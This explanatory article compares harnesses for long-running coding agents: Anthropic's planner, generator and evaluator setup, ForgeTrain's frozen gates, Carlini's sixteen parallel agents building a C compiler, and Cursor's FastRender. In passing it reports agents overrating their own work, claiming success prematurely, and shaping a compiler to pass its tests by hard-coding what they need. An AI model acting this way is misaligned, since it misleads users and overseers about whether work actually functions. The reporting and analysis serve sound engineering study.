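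The failures Anthropic reported are believable without numbers, because it had little reason to exaggerate how badly its own model did by default, and a half-finished feature without notes is an obvious result of running out of context. The claim that these particular files solve the problem needs more support.

In March 2026 Anthropic said that the earlier harness had raised performance well above the baseline, but that the approach had reached its limits and the agent still tended to go off course on more complex tasks. Applications built with its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had "real bugs" when somebody tried to use them. Such bugs are a particular concern with the feature list, because the session that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Anthropic kept dividing the work into tractable pieces and passing structured files between sessions, but its next harness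 had a separate agent do the judging.

That change addressed a question Anthropic had left open in November, which was whether one general-purpose agent works best across contexts or whether specialized agents for testing, quality assurance and code cleanup would do better. The other open question was whether the method works beyond web apps. Anthropic had optimized the demonstration for them and thought some of its lessons would probably apply to work such as scientific research or financial modelling, but hadn't shown it.

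Other developers have changed the sample code in the same direction. *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a third-party package on PyPI derived from it, adds a separate agent for quality assurance. This agent checks each feature's code style, types, unit tests, browser behaviour and agreement with the listed steps, and sends failures back to the developer agent. It can also retest features that passed earlier. The documentation doesn't report whether the resulting apps are better.

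### ForgeTrain: gates the developing agent cannot edit

*ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September 2026, describes a related but much stricter harness. The paper cites Anthropic's harness as the general pattern for long-running coding agents and builds one for a single kind of software, the frameworks that train language models. The agent starts from an empty repository and writes a framework for one particular model on one particular type of hardware, using an established framework, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, as the reference.

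The preparation resembles Anthropic's first session. The agent runs the reference once, records its intermediate results, and writes a sequence of targets called Milestones. Each Milestone has a Gate, a script that checks whether the new framework has reached the target. The harness then freezes the scripts, the recorded results and the test settings, and the developing agent can edit only the framework. A second agent reviews each change for fabricated measurements, altered workloads and weakened tests.

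Development has two stages. First, the new framework must reproduce every recorded value exactly. If x is a value from the reference and y the corresponding value from the new framework, the requirement is

max |x − y| = 0

over all the recorded data. Exact agreement rules out cases where two errors cancel and the overall result merely looks right. It also prevents many optimizations, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The second stage therefore requires only that training quality match the reference, while speed has to increase. Each Gate in this stage measures both in a real training run. Changes that pass become the new baseline, and the harness rolls back those that fail.

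He and colleagues measure speed as model-FLOPs utilization, the share of the hardware's peak computing speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. In all seven combinations of model and hardware, the new framework was faster than its reference, by 4.7% to 33.2%. For a model with half a billion parameters on Nvidia H100 chips, utilization rose from 43.9% to 46.1%. The team also used three of the frameworks for longer training runs. The resulting models' average benchmark scores were within one point of the scores of models trained with the reference, though one model scored more than four points lower on two individual benchmarks.

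Unlike Anthropic's post, the paper includes two experiments with some or all of the harness removed. Without any harness, the agent sped up training by storing optimizer data at lower precision. That can affect the quality of the trained model, so the run produced no verified improvement. In the other experiment, the team kept the Milestones but removed the quality criteria. The agent continued to treat exact agreement with the reference as a requirement and avoided larger changes. Utilization stayed near 37% for 33 rounds, compared with 46.1% with the full harness. It's slightly odd that removing a constraint made the agent more cautious, but telling it clearly what it may change seems to have been as useful as a prohibition.

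Each experiment covers one model, and neither isolates the effect of freezing the Gates. A run with the same Gates left editable would be the closest test of the difference from Anthropic's feature list. The agent writes the Gate scripts itself before the harness locks them, and freezing can't repair a bad Gate.

Gates this strict require a trusted program to compare against. The port from the first section can use the old code, but a new chat website has no such reference, so someone or something still has to judge whether its welcome screen looks right. He and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on larger models or found out how maintainable the generated frameworks are over the long term.

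## Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator: which parts newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic's next harness used a separate agent to judge the app. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator writes the app, and an evaluator opens the running app in a browser, tries it out and grades it. By the time Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic Labs, published the post in March 2026, he had removed some parts of the harness because newer models no longer seemed to need them.

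### Why the builder doesn't grade its own work

In Anthropic's November 2025 harness, the session that built a feature also marked it as passing. Rajasekaran found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person would call it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results.

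Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, and the generator then had specific criticism to respond to. Using a separate evaluator doesn't remove the bias by itself, because the evaluator is also a language model and tends to overrate model-written text and code.

The evaluator also works without seeing the generator's traces, the full record of its reasoning and tool calls. Prabaker and Wilson report that Anthropic tried sharing the traces but preferred a structured handoff, because the evaluator can pick up the generator's mistaken confidence from its reasoning.

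Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The resemblance is loose, because his evaluator only writes feedback for the generator to read, and nothing in the harness trains a model.

He first tried the pair on single web pages. He gave both agents the same four criteria: design quality, originality, craft (spacing, contrast and other basics) and functionality. He gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two. He also gave the evaluator sample assessments with detailed scores, to bring its judgment closer to his own. The evaluator controlled a browser through Playwright, a tool similar to Puppeteer, and wrote a critique of each version. The generator then either refined the page or started again with a different style. A run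 took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

The ninth version of a website for a Dutch art museum was a polished dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth round, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but he regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Even the first version, before any feedback, was noticeably better than a page from a model without the criteria. Part of the improvement therefore came from telling the generator what good design means, which doesn't require an evaluator. The wording also mattered, since a line saying that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

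### Specifications, sprints and contracts

For complete apps, Rajasekaran added the planner so that the user no longer had to write the specification. He told the planner to be ambitious about scope and to look for places where the app could use AI, but to leave most technical details open, because a wrong detail chosen at the start could affect every later step.

The result was still specific, as an excerpt in the appendix of Rajasekaran's post shows. For a program that lets people make retro video games, the planner chose the name RetroForge and began with a project dashboard. It listed what a user wants to do there, such as duplicating an old project as the basis for a new game. It also proposed screen resolutions and tile sizes.

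The generator worked in sprints, the software industry's word for short, planned stretches of work, and took one feature at a time from the specification. Since the specification was deliberately broad, the generator and the evaluator first negotiated a sprint contract, which defined what "done" would mean for that piece of work. They did this by writing files:

1. The generator wrote a proposal for what it would build and how to verify it.
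2. The evaluator read the proposal and replied in the same file or a new one. It could object to excessive scope, weak tests or missing edge cases, as Prabaker and Wilson explain.
3. The two continued until they agreed, and only then did the generator write code.
4. The generator checked its own work and handed it over.
5. The evaluator went through the contract in the running app, testing the interface, the server's responses and the contents of the database.
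6. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed report.

In symbols, if s_i is the score on criterion i and θ_i its threshold, a sprint passes only if

s_i ≥ θ_i for every i from 1 to 4.

Suppose a sprint scores 9 for depth, 4 for functionality, 9 for design and 8 for code, and every threshold is 6. (These numbers are invented, since Rajasekaran doesn't give his.) The average is 7.5, so a rule that required an average of 6 would accept the sprint. The hard thresholds reject it because functionality scored below 6, and a high design score can't make up for features that don't work.

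The contract also avoids a weakness of the November feature list, for which the initializer wrote some 200 entries before any code existed. The agents write each contract just before the work it covers, so they can take the current state of the app into account. But the generator now helps set the standard for its own work, so the evaluator has to reject terms that are too easy. Rajasekaran also doesn't describe anything that stops either agent from editing a contract after they have agreed on it.

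### Two game makers from one sentence

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Opus 4.5. He asked for a retro game maker with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that make up a game's characters and objects), behaviours for the things in the game, and a play mode.

| Setup | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
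| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 |

The harness took 18 times as long and cost about 22 times as much. Its planner turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation, shareable games and an assistant that generates sprites and levels. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria.

The single agent's app looked plausible at first. It had the editors, though the layout wasted space. In play mode, the characters appeared but nothing responded to the keyboard. The code meant to connect the characters to the running game was faulty, and nothing on the screen showed where.

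The full harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, but not a very good one. His character sank into a platform, and he later got stuck at a wall too high to jump over. Like the single agent's version, the app didn't make it clear that users had to create sprites and characters before they could fill a level.

The evaluator's reports help explain the difference. In one case, a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. In another, the Delete key worked only if two variables were set, but clicking a character set just one of them. In a third, the server's routes were in the wrong order, so the server read the word "reorder" in a web address as the number of an animation frame and returned an error. Prabaker and Wilson say this third bug passed the unit tests. They also describe the evaluator's job as reporting defects and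 leaving the diagnosis to the generator, but the Delete key report identified the file and line and proposed a corrected condition.

The evaluator needed tuning before it produced reports like these. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that only appeared in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with and changed its prompt. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

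The comparison is good evidence that $200 of structured work produced a better game maker than $9 of unstructured work. It is much weaker evidence of which part of the structure helped, because the harness had a longer specification, access to Anthropic's guide to frontend design, more time and an evaluator, and the single agent had none of these. Rajasekaran doesn't report spending the same $200 on the single agent, either by running it 22 times and keeping the best result or by looping it for six hours with an instruction to play the game and fix what fails. He also tuned the evaluator to agree with him and then judged the finished apps himself, although the single agent's game didn't respond to the keyboard, which left little room for taste to affect the verdict.

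Prabaker and Wilson describe the harness as an expensive experiment. They say that the complete pattern mainly suits new projects and that its quality scores aren't very comparable between products or runs. When asked for a production tool that Anthropic had built with the harness from start to finish, Prabaker named none.

### Context anxiety and the end of resets

One part of the November harness was already missing from this version: the context resets, which Anthropic had needed because Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early. This tendency is known as "context anxiety". (The name describes a behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.)

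Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the same problem in the coding agent Devin. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to treat the context window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition added reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt, then found a simpler fix. It switched on the million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally. This suggests that the model's estimate of the space left caused the problem more than the amount of text in the window did, and that a reset was only one possible remedy.

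According to Rajasekaran, Opus 4.5 largely lost the tendency, so he removed the resets. The agents worked in one continuous session for the whole build, and the Claude Agent SDK compacted the conversation when necessary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) states more strongly that the tendency was gone in Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight".

The evidence for this removal is better than for the others in one respect, because Anthropic says it ran the same harness on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so only the model changed. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it did, and its accounts conflict on which model was the first without context anxiety. In the Anthropic talk, Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 had it and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The two written posts both give Opus 4.5 as the first model without it, which is more likely, but the disagreement suggests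 that nobody carefully measured when it disappeared.

Results on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that with compaction switched on, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Newer models are better at searching in general, so compaction doesn't explain the whole difference. But the flat result for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that it made poor use of its own summaries, which would be another reason its harness needed written handoffs.

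### Opus 4.6 and the end of sprints

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the three-agent harness by cutting many parts at once, but he couldn't match the earlier results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this. With the new model, he removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the whole app after a build instead of grading each feature. He kept the planner, because without it the generator began coding straight away and produced an app with fewer features.

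| Part of the harness | Sonnet 4.5, November harness | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | After every session | Removed | Removed |
| Division of the work | One feature per session | Sprints | Continuous build |
| Specification | From the user | From the planner | From the planner |
| Judge | The session that built the feature | Evaluator, after each sprint | Evaluator, after each build |
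| Shared files | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic tested the simplified harness by having it build a digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music. The request was again a single sentence. The generator worked coherently for over two hours before the first evaluation. The whole run took just under four hours and cost $124.70. The planner accounted for 46 cents and less than five minutes of that, and three rounds of building and evaluation accounted for the rest.

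| Round | Build time | Evaluation time | Build cost | Evaluation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 min | 8.8 min | $71.08 | $3.24 |
| 2 | 62 min | 6.8 min | $36.89 | $3.09 |
| 3 | 10.9 min | 9.6 min | $5.88 | $4.06 |

After the first build, the evaluator praised the design but found that several central features appeared on screen but weren't interactive. Users couldn't move clips along the timeline, the instruments had no controls, and the effects had no visual editors. After another hour of building, the record button switched on and off but didn't capture sound, and users still couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging their edges. These features were all in the specification or central to the task, but a screenshot might not have revealed the problems.

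The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, and the two extra rounds of building that followed cost another $42.77. Without an evaluator, the run would have ended at $71.54 with clips that didn't move, so the evaluator added about $53 to the cost.

Rajasekaran considers the result far from professional software, but it had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls. He made a short piece of music by giving instructions to the app's built-in agent. Prabaker and Wilson say the app was well developed but the music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check whether the drum track worked but not whether it sounded good.

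In this run, Opus 4.6 built a large app without sprints. Rajasekaran says Opus 4.5 needed them, but the run doesn't establish that. He changed the model, removed the sprints, changed when the evaluations happened and added prompting for the apps' AI features, all at the same time. The game maker and the audio workstation are also different tasks, so the drop from $200 to about $125 doesn't measure how much the changes saved.

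### Does every component compensate for a weakness?

Rajasekaran concludes from these changes that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and that developers should test these assumptions because they may be wrong or go out of date.

Resets fit this description well, because Anthropic added them for a specific weakness in one model and dropped them when the weakness went away. Sprints also fit, but less clearly, because the model and the harness changed together.

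The planner is a harder case. Rajasekaran names only Opus 4.5 as the model for his first version, so the planner and generator were presumably the same model. That model could write a specification, but as the generator it didn't write one unless told to. The planner compensates for this default, which a stronger model could keep, because starting to code immediately is reasonable when a user wants something small. The planner also cost only 46 cents, so there is little reason to remove it except that its ambitious plans make the generator build a larger app.

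Other components don't depend on the model's ability. Nine days after Rajasekaran's post, Anthropic made nearly the same claim about assumptions, but added that harnesses also enforce requirements of cost, security and user experience. For example, a harness can ask the user to confirm an action that is hard to undo, because even a very capable model can't know that the user has changed their mind. It can also arrange the prompt so that the provider can reuse earlier computation, since cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. And it can log tool calls so that people can find out later what happened.

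The evaluator belongs partly in this group, because Rajasekaran found that its value depended on the task. With Opus 4.5, the apps he requested were at the edge of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught important problems throughout. With Opus 4.6, it became unnecessary for some of the same work but still helped with the hardest parts. These findings concern the evaluator's value for improving the app. It is also useful to a user deciding whether to trust the app, who wants evidence from something other than its builder even if the builder made no mistakes.

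Removing one part at a time is also an incomplete test of the assumptions, because parts can substitute for each other. For example, an evaluator may look unnecessary while sprints keep the work small, but become essential once the sprints are removed. Five components that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 versions of a harness. At $125 a run, trying each version once would cost about $4,000, and one run of each would give little indication of which differences were due to chance. Rajasekaran's approach is understandable at these prices, and the principle is good advice for maintaining a harness, but only a handful of runs support it.

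### What 2026's later models still need

Anthropic has continued to remove instructions as its models have improved. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Many of the old rules had begun to conflict with each other or with what users asked for. Anthropic moved some of the text on verification and code review into separate files that Claude can load when it needs them. This is evidence about an interactive coding tool's prompt, not about planners or evaluators.

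Opus 5 does seem to differ from its predecessors in how it checks its own work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide that covers models up to Fable 5.2, says that Opus 5 verifies its work well without instructions. It advises developers to delete such instructions from older prompts because they cause excessive checking, which wastes time and tokens. For other models, the guide still recommends asking for a final check. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* similarly reports that deleting double-check routines written for weaker models improved Fable 5's output, though this is an anecdote about one person's files.

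Rajasekaran built the evaluator because models judged their own work too leniently, and a model that runs more checks on its work isn't necessarily a stricter judge of it. In its July post, Anthropic still suggests separate verifier agents with written criteria, particularly for questions of taste such as what makes a programming interface well designed. Willison reports that the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand, while relying more on automated review for the outer layers of the product.

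Early stopping still needs attention in some later models, although Opus 4.5 was supposed to have eliminated this problem or a similar one. Anthropic warns that Claude may still try to finish as it approaches the context limit, and supplies a prompt telling it that compaction will let it continue. The guide also lists early stopping among the points to watch with Haiku 5.5, and finishing long tasks among those for Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

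The guide brings back the context reset as an option. Anthropic originally needed resets because Sonnet 4.5 performed badly as its context window filled. The guide now suggests that developers consider starting a new context window instead of using compaction, because the latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files.

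## Sixteen parallel loops writing a C compiler

Rajasekaran started with an elaborate harness and removed parts of it, but Nicholas Carlini, another Anthropic researcher, started with a bare loop. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how, in early 2026, he ran sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in endless loops on a shared git repository. Their task was to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. They wrote it from scratch in Rust, using only the standard library and without internet access. They had no planner to divide the work and no orchestrator to assign it.

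### From lock file to merge

Each loop is close to Huntley's one-liner, but it also saves each session's output to a log file. The prompt states the goal and tells the agent to break it into small pieces, keep track of what it's working on, and continue until the result is perfect.

Every loop has its own isolated Docker container, which limits the damage from a bad command. The agent works on a private copy of the code and sends finished changes to the shared repository. The agents communicate only through this repository. The trace below is invented, but the order of the steps and the name of the lock file come from Carlini's post.

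1. A new session starts in container 3 with an empty context. It reads the project's notes, checks the folder `current_tasks/` to see what other agents are working on, and runs some tests. A program with an `if` statement fails.
2. The agent writes a file called `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` and pushes it to the shared repository. This file is the lock.
3. It edits the parser until the test passes.
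4. It pulls the changes that other agents have made in the meantime and merges them with its own. Conflicts are frequent, and the agent resolves them itself.
5. It pushes the result and removes the lock.
6. The session ends, and the loop starts a new one in a fresh container.

Suppose an agent in container 9 chooses the same task at the same moment. Both agents create the lock in their private copies, and container 3 pushes first. By default, git rejects a push from a copy that lacks the newest commits, so container 9's push fails. Its agent then has to pull, which shows it that the lock exists, and it picks another task.

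This works only if both agents choose the same file name. An agent that named its lock `if_parsing.txt` could start on the same task without any conflict. A session that crashed after step 2 would also leave its lock behind, and Carlini doesn't describe a rule for clearing old ones. (A locking scheme at Cursor, whose system the next section covers, failed.)

### Failing tests as a task list

Nobody assigned work to the agents, so they usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, and the tests largely determined what was obvious. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He thinks the verifier must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

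For most of the project, parallel work was easy. A compiler test suite contains hundreds of small programs that pass or fail independently, so the sixteen agents could each work on a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent took on a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua, and tried to get it to compile.

This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because building and starting a kernel is effectively one large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini doesn't explain why the locks didn't prevent this. Even perfect locks would have left fifteen agents idle, since the first bug hid all the later ones.

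Some agents had standing jobs instead of fixing failing tests. One merged duplicate code, a problem Huntley had also seen in his loops. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the speed of the programs it produced, the quality of the Rust code, and the documentation.

### Using GCC to split the kernel

Carlini got the agents working on different bugs again by using GCC, the established open-source compiler. A kernel consists of many source files that are compiled separately before a linker joins them, so one build can use two compilers. His new test script compiled a random majority of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the script moved some of Claude's files to GCC and tried again.

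Take a kernel with 16 files, of which Claude's compiler gets files 5 and 12 wrong. Two agents draw different sets of four files, and GCC compiles everything else:

| Build | Agent A's files for Claude's compiler | Kernel | Agent B's files for Claude's compiler | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 9, 14 | breaks | 3, 7, 12, 16 | breaks |
| 2 | 2, 5 | breaks | 3, 7 | works |
| 3 | 5 | breaks | 12 | breaks |

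Agent A now works on file 5 and agent B on file 12, and neither needs to know about the other's bug. Each agent finds its bug by bisection. Each build roughly halves the suspects, so finding one bad file among m takes about log₂ m builds. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the finished compiler, counted 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9. If an agent drew a tenth of them, it would need about nine builds.

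Giving most of the files to GCC matters because bisection is simplest when a sample contains exactly one bad file. If the kernel has b bad files and each file goes to Claude's compiler with probability p, the chance of drawing exactly one is

b·p·(1−p)^{b−1}

With ten bad files, that comes to 39% for p = 0.1 but only 1% for p = 0.5. (Carlini doesn't report the share he used.)

Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair. For example, a function in one file might return a number with garbage in bits that its caller in the other file should ignore. GCC's code for the caller ignores those bits, but the faulty code from Claude's compiler reads them. Each file works when GCC compiles the other, so bisection can't isolate the bug to either one. Testing every pair among 2,844 files would take about four million builds.

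Carlini used delta debugging for these cases. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) explains that the method removes pieces of a failing input until it can't remove any more. Here the input is the set of files that go to Claude's compiler, and the method shrinks it until only the files that together cause the failure remain.

Like ForgeTrain's gates, this method needs a trusted program to compare against, which someone writing a compiler for a new language wouldn't have.

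### Notes, short output and sampled tests

New sessions spent a significant part of their time orienting themselves, so Carlini told the agents to maintain detailed READMEs and progress files. Agents that got stuck often also kept a list of failed approaches. Fifteen other agents could read these notes while the work was still going on, whereas notes in the harnesses covered so far mainly served the next session.

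The notes became long. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an experienced compiler writer, found a README in each of 32 source folders, and their average length was 560 lines. He guessed the READMEs were edited versions of the prompts, but Carlini's instructions are a simpler explanation.

Test results also had to fit the agents' limits. The test script printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log. Each error went on one line with the word ERROR, so an agent could find it with a text search instead of reading the whole log. The script also calculated summary statistics in advance.

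Claude had no sense of time either, and would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped it. Carlini added a `--fast` option, on by default, that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so if a test began to fail, the agent knew that something had changed. The samples differed between agents, and Carlini says that together they covered all the files.

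That last claim needs qualification, because with sixteen independent 10% samples, the chance that a given test is in at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With 1% samples it is only 15%. Unless the samples changed over time or the script coordinated them, some tests ran only when an agent used the full suite. Near the end, Carlini noticed that new features frequently broke old ones, and these gaps in testing may have contributed. He responded with a continuous integration pipeline, which tests each change automatically, and with stricter rules against commits that broke existing code.

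### What $20,000 bought

The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines.

An average session therefore cost about $10 and generated 70,000 tokens. The total output was 1,400 tokens per line of the compiler, far more than a line of Rust needs, so most of it must have gone into reasoning, commands, tests, documentation and code that later sessions replaced. The price leaves out Carlini's time, which he doesn't report, and the decades of work by other people behind GCC and the test suites.

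Carlini reports that the compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It builds a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, and it can compile PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and the game Doom. He had given the same project to earlier models as a benchmark. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, so using a stronger model probably accounts for much of the result.

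He also lists serious limitations:

- On x86, Linux needs some 16-bit code to start up, and it must fit within 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for this part.
- The assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.
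- Attempts to fix these problems often broke something else, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

The agents kept working after the post, and the project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, is more optimistic than the post. It claims a complete assembler and linker and calls the compiler a drop-in replacement for GCC, though Carlini had said it wasn't one yet. Claude wrote all of the README except one paragraph, in which a person warns that the documentation may contain false claims, that nobody has validated the code, and that people shouldn't use it.

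### Outside tests

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler, which could build a kernel, couldn't compile "Hello world", the usual first program in any language and the example in the project's own README. On fresh installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, the compiler stopped because it couldn't find `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`, which are header files (files of declarations that programs share). According to harshanu.space, it was looking in the wrong folders. This probably happened because the folders on the agents' machines were arranged in a way that worked and no test used a machine with a different arrangement.

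In the same independent test, the compiler compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the build then failed with 40,784 linker errors. This doesn't refute Carlini's claim about Linux. The tester used GCC for the 16-bit code and files already written in assembly language, but for the rest apparently used Claude's assembler and linker, which Carlini had already called buggy.

SQLite compiled with Claude's compiler returned correct answers to every query, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimized GCC took two hours and six minutes. One query accounted for 98% of that time, taking 7,432 seconds compared with 0.047 seconds with GCC.

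The two versions probably searched the data in different ways, perhaps because Claude's compiler had mistranslated the code that chooses the search method. Tests that check only the answers would never catch such a bug. The tester instead claimed that each step was several times slower and that the delay compounded over a billion steps. This can't be right, because a program whose steps all take ten times as long takes ten times as long overall. GCC's version also can't have executed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, which would be over 20 billion a second. Without that query, the benchmark took roughly two minutes, still slow but much closer to what Carlini had described.

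Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the compiler's source code in February. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it a "competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept the architecture consistent across the system. The first major commit had laid out the basic structure, which presumably made it easier for sixteen agents to work on separate parts.

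Lattner's main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C in general. According to a summary in gu-log's *Swift Creator Chris Lattner Reviews Claude's C Compiler* (2026), the worst example is that the compiler doesn't properly read the system's header files and instead hard-codes the parts its tests need. He concludes that it won't work well on programs very different from those in its test suite. Other flaws listed in the summary are a code generator that rereads its own assembly text and very poor handling of errors in the user's code.

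The Shape of Code found a related gap in the compiler, which accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. It attributes this to the training data, since most published code compiles. Carlini's tests are another possible explanation, because compiling working projects checks that a compiler accepts correct programs but rarely checks that it rejects invalid ones.

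John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, checked how narrow the compiler was. Earlier tests had found that the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 programs generated by one tool, Csmith, and 5 of 101 generated by another, YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, shortened each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex fix the cause. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more wrong results.

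Other C compilers have bugs too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith and reported that every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. But Regehr considers the 11 bugs found in this compiler the kind of basic mistakes a serious compiler wouldn't contain, and says it isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

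Still, Regehr's result counts against the more pessimistic reading of Lattner's review. As Regehr points out, the agents could have specialized the design so heavily for its tests that nobody could repair it, but they hadn't done so for the part of C that his tools cover. The tools don't cover everything, though. The one failing program he prints declares `printf` itself and uses no header files, so it doesn't test the part of the compiler that Lattner criticizes most strongly.

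Both reviewers also noticed how much existing material the model could draw on. Lattner says that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself. The Shape of Code searched elsewhere for a selection of the compiler's comments and found no matches, but a translation needn't preserve comments. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. They couldn't look up code during the run, but the model had already learned from other compilers in training. The same harness might do much worse on a program with fewer well-known precedents.

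### What Carlini did during the run

Carlini's part in the project was broader than the README describes. According to the README, a person wrote test cases but never helped Claude debug the code or commented on its quality. Carlini also drafted the requirements and specified some of the design, including an intermediate representation suited to several rounds of optimization. He found test suites, wrote build scripts for other projects, watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When the agents broke each other's work, he added the integration pipeline, and when all sixteen got stuck on the kernel, he wrote the GCC comparison.

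A critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* similarly said that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and working around obstacles. The agents wrote the compiler without direct supervision, but they would probably have remained stuck on the kernel if Carlini had left after the first day. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent could have come up with the GCC comparison, since none had that job.

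Carlini also decided when the work would stop. As in Anthropic's November harness, an agent that declared the work finished only ended its own session. The one exception was an agent that accidentally stopped its own loop by running `pkill -9 bash`, which terminates every running copy of the shell, including the script that would have restarted the agent. Carlini's figures cover two weeks, but he planned to let Claude keep pushing changes after he published them.

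## Planners and workers: Cursor's browser and the port of Bun

Carlini's sixteen agents chose their own tasks and used lock files to avoid interfering with each other. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, tried a similar approach while building a web browser called FastRender. It replaced that approach with one in which some agents plan the work and others carry it out. Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer who started FastRender as a side project, describes the new approach in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post of 14 January 2026.

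### Equal agents and a shared file

Lin began with a single agent, according to *Towards self-driving codebases*, his longer follow-up of 5 February. He asked Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine in detail and kept telling it to continue. It lost track of its work, got stuck on details and often claimed success when it was far from finished. Lin then had an agent work out which parts depended on which, and manually started agents on parts that could be built in parallel. They produced more code, but the results weren't much better because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

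In the first real multi-agent version, all agents had equal status and shared one file that listed each agent's task. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and some edited the file without locking it. More prompting didn't help.

Even when the locking worked, twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three. If an agent needs time T for a task and holds the lock for h of that time, the lock limits the whole group to the output of

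T / h

agents, however many there are. A limit of two to three means that agents held the lock for between a third and a half of their working time, if nothing else slowed them down. Updating a line in a file should take seconds. Carlini's locks avoided this queue because each one covered a single task, so an agent working on the parser didn't block one working on the linker.

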